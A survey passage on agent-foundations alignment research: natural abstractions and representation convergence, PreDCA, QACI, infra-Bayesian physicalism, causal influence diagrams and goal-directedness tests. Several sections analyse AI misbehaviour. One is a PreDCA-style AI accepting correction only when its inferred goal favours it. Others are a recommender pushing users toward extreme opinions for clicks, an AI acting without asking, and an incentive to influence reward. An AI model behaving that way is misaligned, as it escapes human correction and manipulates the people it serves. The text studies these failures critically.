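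Both conditions are statements of conditional independence, explicitly so in the case of mediation. Redundancy means that once X₁ is known, Λ is independent of everything else, even of a second copy of itself, and Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams show it this way. The theorem reduces part of ontology identification to statistical independence, which is much better understood. However, statistical independence can't express logical connections, so the conditions don't work for mathematical concepts.

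The theorem doesn't locate a natural latent inside a neural network either. Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that training makes certain internal structures match the natural abstractions in the environment. Researchers would then know which parts of a network to look at.

### Do different networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample evidence that minds share concepts. For example, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from pictures.

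Huh's team gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model placed closest to it and measured how much the lists overlapped. Two lists with three items in common score 0.3. The lists from more capable language models overlapped more with those from vision models.

Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities between items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that these measures favour large networks (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). A wide network can score above zero even when compared with unrelated data, and a deep one has more pairs of layers to compare, so a good match is more likely to arise by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and seeing how high the mismatched pairs scored. After this correction, the correlation between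 a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

A collection of 1,024 pictures may be too small to reveal much. If it contains only one car, the car's nearest neighbour might be a bus, and any two sensible models would match it with the bus. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 15 million. A vision model could then find another car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between text and images fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so the fall wasn't just due to having more items to choose from.

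When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the overlap stayed steady as the collection grew. Text and vision models therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions made the two kinds of model more similar, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning tests were no longer becoming more similar to vision models.

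The most recent of these studies, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), found more convergence in one respect, with agreement that extends beyond close neighbours. It connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, then checked which links two models had in common. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain.

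When they also required the lengths of the links to match, under a moderately strict rule, only 5.5% of the agreement remained. A steep fall was inevitable, because that rule discounts a shared link by more than 99% if its lengths differ by 5%. The tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened, which is more informative than the fall itself. This study used the same 1,024 pictures as Huh's, so the objection about small collections applies to it too.

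The evidence for people is more limited. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites earlier findings that patterns of brain response are partly preserved from one person to another. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says that most results for artificial networks suggest some convergence can sometimes be found, but that it is unclear how far the Platonic hypothesis holds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to.

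Agreement on coarse categories seems well established, which helps with concepts like "car". It helps less with the vault problem, which depends on the difference between a diamond and a perfect fake. The agreement may also come partly from the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. These experiments don't test natural latents directly, either. They measure whether two networks arrange items similarly, while the theorem concerns whether one network's concept determines another's, which can be true even if the arrangements are very different.

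### One set of concepts or many

Koepke and colleagues suggest that different kinds of model have different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it. For example, a tick perceives largely warmth, while a bat perceives largely echoes. Both animals survive, so many sets of concepts may be workable, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

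A commenter on *The Plan* has a related worry that goals and agency may not be precise concepts. Pressure is precise because a few causes explain it, but goals may summarize billions of partly independent causes, in a way that depends on how a particular mind happened to develop. The commenter still expects precise concepts to exist. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that an AI might have only very fuzzy concepts of the things people care about.

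The theorem partly resolves this, because any two exact natural latents over the same two parts of the world are equivalent. Rival sets of concepts can therefore arise only where the agents divide the world differently or where no natural latent exists.

Wentworth's other replies in *The Plan − 2023 Version* come from physics and biology. When many billiard balls collide on a frictionless table, the slightest uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until only their total energy helps predict the distant future. Only a mind that knew the starting positions almost perfectly could do better. A superintelligence with very good but imperfect measurements would face the same limit as a human, so both would have reason to use the concept of energy.

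This is convincing for gases, where chaos wipes out the details, but living things are good at preserving details. A person's wishes may depend on connections in their brain that have lasted for decades. All the information that persists could count as a natural latent between the person today and the same person tomorrow, but it would be enormous. An AI and a human could still disagree about how to divide that information into wishes, habits and beliefs.

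The biological reply draws on Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Gene regulatory networks are full of structure that people can understand, even though mutations can easily connect almost any regulatory protein to almost any gene. Wentworth, who had once told a professor that evolved systems would never make sense, changed his mind partly because of this book. He says people were similarly surprised around 2015, when Chris Olah found recognizable structure in neural networks. When a system looks hopelessly complicated, Wentworth suspects that someone has chosen the wrong units to describe it. Describing a neural network as a decision tree, for instance, requires an absurdly large tree.

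These examples show that complicated systems often have at least one description that people can understand, but not that there is only one or that an AI would use the same one. Wentworth's diagnosis is also hard to test, because a researcher who fails to find clear concepts in a network can always blame the choice of units.

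## Locating a person inside an AI's model and inferring what they want

Retargeting the search requires researchers to choose which concept in an AI's model should become its goal. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy would have the AI look for a person instead of a concept. Her proposal is called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and it has three stages:

1. **Detection:** for each hypothesis about the universe, the AI lists the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These are its precursors.
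2. **Classification:** it works out which precursors are people, and which of them is its user.
3. **Assistance:** it infers the user's utility function and chooses the policy that serves it best. (A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation.)

The AI considers only what the user was like before the AI started running. It can't change the past, so it can't make its goal easier by manipulating the user. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms, the goal is unriggable. But once the AI is confident that it has understood its user, it will accept correction only to the extent that doing so is favored by the utility function it inferred. Kosoy lists this as a weakness.

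Gillen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, describe a simpler and less rigorous version. They assume an AI like EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans using a learned model of its environment. The world model learns only to predict observations. One program, the "Agentometer", looks for agents in the world model, and another picks out the operator, the person the AI should serve. A "Utiliscope" then turns the operator's policy into a probability distribution over utility functions. The designers connect the part that chooses actions only when these programs work well enough. Gillen and colleagues built a toy version with very short lists of possible policies, environments and goals. The agent in it was already separate from the environment, so the toy version didn't test finding an agent inside a world model.

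### Intelligence as a number of bits

Both schemes need to measure how well an agent pursues a given goal. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, do this by comparing the agent's policy with policies drawn at random. Let π* be the agent's policy, π a random one, and V(π) the expected utility of following π. The agent's intelligence with respect to that utility function is

g = −log₂ P(V(π) ≥ V(π*))

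If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as the agent's policy, g is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If half of random policies do, g is 1 bit.

Suppose a shopper visits five market stalls. Each sells four things, exactly one of them red, and she buys the red one every time. Someone who chose at random would do this with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1/1,024, so if her goal is to buy red things, her intelligence is 10 bits. But any behavior looks perfectly intelligent if the goal is to behave in exactly that way, so she also gets 10 bits for the goal of buying an apple at the first stall, a pomegranate at the second, and so on through her actual purchases.

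The schemes therefore favor simple goals. If K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U, then

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(V(π) ≥ V(π*)) = 2^(g − K(U))

A goal's probability doubles with each extra bit of intelligence, g, and halves with each extra bit of description length, K(U). Suppose "red things" takes 5 bits to describe and the list of purchases takes 12. A third candidate is that all outcomes are equally good to her, which might take 1 bit to describe. Every policy then does as well as hers, so g is 0. The table gives g − K(U) for each goal.

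| Red purchases | She wants red things | She wants this exact list | She wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.3 − 5 = −1.7 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If all five purchases are red, "red things" is 128 times as likely as the exact list. If one isn't, the method treats it as a mistake and still concludes that she wants red things. With two mistakes, it slightly favors "nothing". Gillen and colleagues hope the method will likewise interpret human irrationality as lower intelligence instead of odd exceptions in the goal. They expect the balance between intelligence and simplicity would need adjusting, perhaps by testing the method on simple agents with known goals.

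The result also depends on how the random policies are drawn. A commenter on the overview *PreDCA* points out that if all sequences of actions are equally likely, the exact-list problem returns for anyone who acts often enough. Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and a 300-bit program reproduces them all. The goal "do what this program does" takes about 300 bits to describe, and only one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ achieves it, so it scores 700. Suppose the person also serves an ordinary goal, which takes 100 bits to describe, better than all but one random policy in 2⁶⁰⁰. That goal scores only 500.

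The solution is to favor simple policies too, for example by generating them from random programs. The person's policy is then generated with probability about 2⁻³⁰⁰, so g can't exceed about 300 for any goal, and the copycat goal scores roughly zero. An ordinary goal can score well above zero if few simple policies serve it as well as the person's policy does.

### Thermostats, chess programs and people

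Researchers can also use the score g − K(U) to find agents, since a program that scores highly for some goal is probably pursuing it. However, simple devices can also score highly. Suppose a thermostat correctly turns the heating on or off at each of 40 readings. A policy that chooses at random each time has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of doing as well. If "keep the room at 20 degrees" takes 15 bits to describe, the thermostat scores 40 − 15 = 25. A person whose wishes take 500 bits to describe would outscore it only if a random policy had less than a one in 2⁵²⁵ chance of serving those wishes as well as the person does.

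Favoring simple policies lowers the thermostat's score, because a short program can do its job. A chess program is harder to rule out, because its goal is easy to describe and it is much closer to perfect at chess than people are at pursuing their own goals. Gillen and colleagues list thermometers, chess bots and evolution among the things that might score higher than people. They suggest a formula that favors intelligence only up to a point, since people are good at pursuing their goals but far from perfect. They also concede that the program that recognizes the operator may have to be very robust.

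PreDCA also requires a candidate to be a precursor, meaning something that could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. A thermostat normally isn't one, because if it had behaved differently, the laboratory would have been cold but the AI would still exist. Evolution is a precursor, so the classification stage has to remove it.

### What behavior leaves open

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result that seems to rule out inferring what people want from their behavior. They explain behavior using a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A shopper who buys red things might want them and choose well, hate them and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and buy them out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same purchases at every stall she could ever visit, so watching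 her for longer doesn't help.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Replacing "choose the best" with "choose the worst" adds almost nothing to the length of a description. The true explanation of a person would include their values and all their biases, so it would probably be longer than an artificial one such as "they want to do whatever they do".

A commenter put this objection to Gillen and colleagues, who replied that their method also favors intelligent agents. This rules out the strangest explanations, such as that the shopper hates red things. If she did, every policy would do at least as well as hers, so g would be zero. The reply is consistent with the theorem, which shows that inferring what people want requires some assumption beyond behavior and simplicity. The method assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

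The assumption is reasonable for shopping, but it fails where people are reliably bad at getting what they want. Someone who smokes every day and wishes they didn't will look more competent at obtaining cigarettes than at staying healthy, so the method may conclude that they want to smoke. Gillen and colleagues acknowledge that people might score poorly on the goals they would endorse, and that the method would then find a simple goal they wouldn't endorse. They think people are more likely to be close enough to maximizing something sensible, but call this an empirical question.

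Another comment on *PreDCA* compares two goals: happiness as measured by certain chemicals in the brain, and happiness as people would understand it after much more thought, which excludes keeping everyone's brain in a vat. An ordinary person's behavior probably serves both about equally well. If the second goal takes 20 more bits to describe, the method assigns it about one-millionth the probability of the first.

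Kosoy's version considers both an agent's outward behavior and the calculations it performs on the way to a decision, which she compares to conscious thoughts. This might reveal that the smoker wants to stop, but only if someone can specify which processes in a brain count as calculations. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests modeling people as they want to be modeled. The AI would use the preferences it infers to revise its choice of model. That seems closer to what people would accept, but the commenter says that attempts to formalize it hide the hard problems in undefined parameters.

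The AI will remain somewhat uncertain about what people want, and it has to handle that uncertainty correctly. Suppose it can put everyone into permanent artificial bliss, and it believes there is a 60% chance that people want this and a 40% chance that they would hate it. Acting is worth 100 in the first case and −100 in the second, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Asking first and acting only if people say yes has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the AI should ask.

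But if the AI combines the two possibilities into one fixed utility function, it values bliss at 20 whatever people say. Asking first gives it only a 60% chance of getting that 20, for an expected value of 12, so it doesn't ask. A commenter worries that Gillen and colleagues' design has this flaw because it extracts the utility function and then handles it separately from the world model. PreDCA seems to avoid the flaw by inferring a separate utility function under each hypothesis about the world.

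### Deciding which programs are running

PreDCA must identify which programs the universe is running before it can score them. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is meant to provide a way to do this.

The theory starts from a problem with AIs whose hypotheses describe what they will observe. If someone throws a towel over such an AI's camera, the AI takes seriously the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then the laws of nature change. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of what the AI sees. A physicist would find it absurd, because the camera is a complicated object that plays no special role in nature.

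Kosoy and Appel's agent instead describes the universe from outside and then looks for itself in it. It has joint beliefs about the physical world and the output of every program, and the bridge transform uses the connection between the two to determine which programs are running. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains informally that the universe is running a program if the world would look different under different outputs of that program. For example, the program is running if a robot would turn left when the output is 0 and right when it is 1.

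In intermediate cases, the answer is a probability. Suppose a lamp is red with probability 0.9 if a program returns 0 and 0.3 if it returns 1, and is green whenever it isn't red. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for red and 0.1 for green, or 0.4 in total, so the probability that the program is running is at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The full transform describes this with possible sets of answers to all computations. One set might include 7 × 9 = 63, and another might include 7 × 9 = 16. For a given physical history, the transform finds the sets that can't be told apart using that history. If all of them include 7 × 9 = 63, something in the universe has computed 7 × 9. If the product differs between them, Ogren (2025) explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, nobody has ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

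This test depends on logical counterfactuals because it supposes different outputs for a program whose output is fixed. Infra-Bayesianism represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by the distribution under which it does worst. To suppose that a program returns 0, the agent keeps only the distributions that give every other output a probability of zero. This avoids dividing by zero as long as the agent's original set leaves both outputs open. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that nearly every program is always running. The agent must also leave its own future actions open in the same way.

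An agent can use the transform to find itself. It takes its own source code with the input "I see a red room" and imagines two cases, one where the code responds by raising the left hand and one where it responds by raising the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the agent with that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The same test can find other people's decisions, since a person also turns observations into actions.

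Kosoy and Appel also use it to deal with ontology, by attaching value to computations instead of physical objects. An AI that makes diamonds would start with a theory of physics that defines "diamond", then check whether the universe is running the relevant parts of a simulation of that theory. The AI could discover new physics without losing its goal, because the goal never refers to the AI's current theory. But someone still has to write the original definition, and Kosoy and Appel don't yet know what to do if the theory involves chance.

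In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto (2022) objects that the transform finds more than the programs that are running. He imagines one program that searches for a proof that a set of axioms is consistent, and another that searches for a contradiction in them. At most one can succeed. Even if the universe runs only the first, changing the output of the second would change the world, because the two outputs are logically connected. The transform therefore finds every program whose output the universe has information about, which is a much larger group.

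Soto doubts that a small adjustment could fix this, because it seems built into the framework. The problem may do little harm if the AI only needs to know what its user would decide. It is more serious if the AI cares about the programs themselves, because a good enough prediction of someone's suffering could then count as the suffering itself.

### Why more computation can never be worse

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise the most damaging objection to their theory, which is that the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. A closer look at the world might always reveal a small feature that depends on another program, so the transform can't rule out that any number of further programs are running.

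Suppose an agent plans for the worst case, and it would be terrible for a certain program to run. The worst case includes that program running whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. The agent's preferences can affect its choices only if they satisfy the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more programs never makes things worse.

In discussing their work, Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room. It may see neither room, only the red one, only the green one, or, if there are two copies of it, both. Under the principle, seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best, but the agent may rank the other two as it likes. Death is therefore always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself never does harm. If the agent is unselfish, no world can be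 worse than one in which everything it cares about is destroyed.

Most people can imagine fates worse than death, so this principle is a poor fit for a theory meant to represent human wishes. Kosoy and Appel consider that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who prefer death may be giving some weight to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the principle. They argue that an AI with monotonic preferences would usually act well. It would go badly wrong only when the alternative to total destruction was something worse, and by then something must already have failed. This is little reassurance, because a wrong choice would matter most in those cases.

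Ogren proposes a fix, the "conservative" bridge transform, based on mathematics by Kosoy. It keeps only the possibilities in which as few programs as possible are running, along with whatever else consistency requires. This makes it possible to infer that a program isn't running, so preferences no longer have to be monotonic.

The repair creates a problem when an agent has no idea what a program returns or whether the world depends on it. The old transform leaves every possibility open, but the conservative one rules out any connection between the program and the world. If the agent then learns that the program must return 1, the conservative transform implies that the program is running, so new information has restored a possibility that the transform had excluded.

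Kosoy and Appel mentioned a patch of this kind in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren considers monotonicity resolved, but says the largest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory for these agents. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the patch works.

### Finding the right person

PreDCA's first stage uses another counterfactual: an agent is a precursor if the AI's program would not have run had that agent followed some other policy. This definition fails under a hypothesis in which an engineer is certain to build the AI, because supposing that she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis and leaves no possibilities to consider. The same problem arises when an agent that is certain to take the $5 tries to imagine taking the $10. Kosoy suggests using a vaguer version of the hypothesis that leaves the engineer's choice open.

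Kosoy proposes identifying the user as the precursor closest to the AI in cause and effect. The user sees what the AI displays almost immediately, while a distant programmer sees it later or never. The AI could measure this closeness by supposing that one agent acts at random and calculating how much the other's observations would reveal about the action.

Someone could deliberately mislead this procedure. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses might conclude that it is inside a simulation, whose builder would then be its precursor. Kosoy therefore wants the AI to discard any hypothesis in which its precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. When she described the protocol, she said she had no concrete plan for building a classifier that could do this well enough, partly because it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

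Soto expects that a rough model of human thinking would not be enough, since the AI would search so many hypotheses that some impostors would resemble people very closely. He suspects that this search has the same dangers as searching directly for a safe AI. Kosoy is more hopeful and conjectures, though nobody has proved it, that the AI and its user would come to agree about the world because each can see what the other sees. An impostor would then have to deceive the user as well.

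### Replacing someone's decisions

Gillen and colleagues left out the bridge transform, so they needed another way to find the operator in a neural network. By the end of *Finding Goals in the World Model*, Gillen had concluded that the key difficulty was identifying agents, or even just computations, in the world model and replacing them counterfactually. He added that he now understood much better why Kosoy had developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which solves the problem in theory.

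The difficulty is hard to avoid because calculating g for an operator requires agent detection, counterfactuals and ontology identification. The designers must first find whatever part of the world model makes her decisions. They must then replace that part with one random policy after another, leaving the rest of the world unchanged. Finally, they must use candidate utility functions to compare the resulting futures, which the model describes in its own variables.

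Gillen and colleagues don't know, even in principle, how to locate a person inside an AI's model. One could test every subnetwork of the model, or every pair of regions in its activations, but a person may not correspond to any of these. They hope that research on natural abstractions will provide a list of the objects in a model, or that designers can force a network to represent agents in a recognizable way.

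It is also unclear when the replacement should begin. If a random policy takes over just before the operator would die in an accident, every policy does equally badly and her measured intelligence is zero. Starting at her birth seems odd, and it may be hard to determine when an agent's life began. Testing policies in a range of simple imaginary worlds instead would reward agents that do well in unrealistic ones.

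The third step is difficult because how simple a description is depends on the language it is written in. "Red things" may take 5 bits in a model with a variable for color, but hundreds in one that represents only wavelengths and the cells of the eye. If the AI's concepts differ greatly from human ones, a preference for short descriptions may lead it to a goal that no human would think of.

One commenter asks why the designers need the formula, since if they can extract a person's complete policy from a network, they could surely see which preferences become active when the AI thinks about its operator, and use those. Gillen and colleagues reply that their measure depends only on how well a computation achieves goals, so it should still work if the AI represents people in a way that nobody recognizes. They add that it can pick out the best match from a crude list, even if the list includes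 computations that are only part of an agent. The reply is fair, but it does not explain how to produce the list.

### Locating a file instead of a person

Tamsin Leake's QACI, which stands for question-answer counterfactual interval, avoids searching for agents. Orthogonal, an organization that works on agent foundations, calls it its best candidate for a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it. The idea is roughly as follows:

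1. Before the AI runs, someone receives a long file of random data, which serves as the question. They work for a fixed period, such as a day, and save an answer in a second file.
2. The AI's goal contains a mathematical rule for finding both files in its model of the world.
3. The AI works out what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, such as what the AI's goal should be. It then pursues that answer.

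The imagined person can say what they want, so nobody has to infer it from their choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply. They could ask imagined copies of themselves new questions, which would let them spend far more than one day on the answer. They might still make a mistake, and the AI would act on it.

QACI needs much less ontology identification than PreDCA because it has to locate a long random file rather than a human being. The file is easier to specify because it is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else by chance. Holtman's input terminal is also easier to specify than a person. But copies of QACI's file also exist in backups, in the computer's memory and perhaps in the AI's own records, so the rule has to select one physical copy as the question and define what it would mean for that copy to be different.

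The counterfactual is as difficult as before. Nobody ever receives QACI's second question, so the AI has no real cases to learn from, whereas the counterfactual oracle could learn from cases in which nobody read its answer. The AI must also treat the second question as an intervention rather than an observation. Otherwise it would conclude that someone had decided to ask about the AI's goal that morning, and it would predict the answer of a person in that different world.

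## Using causal diagrams to find agents and their incentives

PreDCA needs a rule for recognizing agents in a world model that an AI has learned. Designers face a smaller version of this problem when they want to know, before building a system, what it will try to influence. They can sketch the system as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of variable. Decisions are the choices an agent makes using the information available to it, utilities are what the agent tries to maximize, and chance variables are everything else.

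Tom Everitt and other researchers, many of them at DeepMind, proposed inferring an agent's incentives from the arrows in a causal diagram. An agent has a reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. If a variable the agent should leave alone lies on such a path, the designers change the system so that it no longer does.

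Suppose a news site's recommender earns a point for each click today and tomorrow. A calm article gets a click with probability 0.6 and doesn't change the user's opinions, so tomorrow's probability is also 0.6. An angry article gets a click with probability 0.5, but it makes the user's opinions more extreme, which raises tomorrow's probability to 0.9. The expected total is 1.2 clicks for the calm article and 1.4 for the angry one, so the recommender chooses the angry one. In the diagram, the reason appears as a path from the article to the user's new opinions and then to tomorrow's clicks.

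In 2021 Everitt and his co-authors suggested rewarding predicted clicks instead, using a model of the user's original opinions. The redrawn diagram has no arrow from the new opinions to the utility. The angry article is now worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the recommender chooses the calm one.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show that this conclusion depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted the model to past users' clicks, it may have learned that people who see an angry article click more the next day. The angry article is then worth 1.4 again, although the diagram hasn't changed. The path-specific method for delicate state avoids this by calculating the clicks differently, but its diagram can look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that designers can trust such a diagram only if nothing except the agents' policies adapts to how the rest of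 the system works.

Designers can also be wrong about which parts are agents. Many reinforcement learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. Paul Christiano pointed to a reasonable-looking diagram of such a system in which only the critic is an agent. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so a designer would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either, even though the actor and critic together plainly are.

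### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues therefore propose a test for agents. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Changing the ice or the cheese changes the best choice:

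| Mouse goes the way it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

To represent such changes, the method adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, specifying how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the distribution of the cheese. Putting the mouse in the left-hand square intervenes on its position in one run, whereas changing how slippery the ice is for every run, and giving the mouse time to learn, intervenes on a mechanism.

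The procedure recovers the diagram from experiments:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary the first. If the second responds, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese.
2. For each arrow into a policy, check whether the agent cares about the variable for its own sake. To do this, cut the variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the diagram, so the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is likely to be.
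3. Check that the policy adapts because of its consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it should stop adapting to the cheese as well.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the one at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The procedure finds two agents when applied to the actor and critic. The rule for identifying incentives from a diagram covers only diagrams with one agent, so a designer would need a new rule or a coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent. The coarser diagram does show an incentive to influence the reward.

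Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change, that the experimenters can set each mechanism as they like, and that different agents have separate utilities. If a robot shares its user's utility function, the procedure labels the two as one agent. This failure matters for alignment because many designers want an AI that shares its user's goals.

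Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history the experimenters include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Language models are harder to classify because a model with fixed weights can still change its plans when someone tells it that circumstances have changed.

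MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. If one draws the mouse, ice and cheese without marking any mechanisms, the procedure finds no agent, even though the model is essentially the same. A commenter on the forum summary of *Discovering Agents* adds that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which makes it harder to separate one run from the rules that govern all runs.

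### Judging from behavior alone

An earlier test needs no interventions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behavior. A device follows a rule that maps what it senses to what it does. An agent pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly. The observer gives the two explanations equal prior probability and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / (P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device))

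In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four colored balloons. The possible devices choose each move based on the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. Each possible agent tries to reach one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
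|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The result can depend heavily on which kinds of agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns back towards a different one. If the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. If the observer allows for agents that change their goals, the odds favour the agent explanation by an even larger factor.

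Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. A system that makes one yes-or-no choice gives the observer too little behavior to tell the explanations apart. The test is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between two categories with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses. For a single decision with n options,

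MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

where d is the option the system takes, and π_β predicts each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). A β of zero means choosing at random, and a large β means nearly always choosing the best option. For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the terms.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, there is no ice, and a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

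In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for agents that pursued their reward perfectly. When the goal was one square, MEG for the true reward was 37.8. With three goal squares it fell to 16.8, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. They also trained a neural network to search for the reward that best predicted the behavior. With three goal squares, the reward it found had an MEG of 33.6, since the agent always headed for the nearest ones and so seemed to have a narrower goal. With one goal square, the reward it found had an MEG of 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, so the search can miss the best explanation even in a grid this small.

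### Tests on language models

A system may also do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, which tells us little about its goals. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first measured how well models did each part of a task alone. They then calculated

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

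Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 18 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure them. It builds a 17 cm tower, so its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025. The measurements were noisy, so measuring each block several times improved accuracy. Every model measured less carefully when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but continued to take one measurement of each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

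These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that pursued a different goal would get a low score, which wouldn't show what that other goal was, and people worried about safety would most like to know that.

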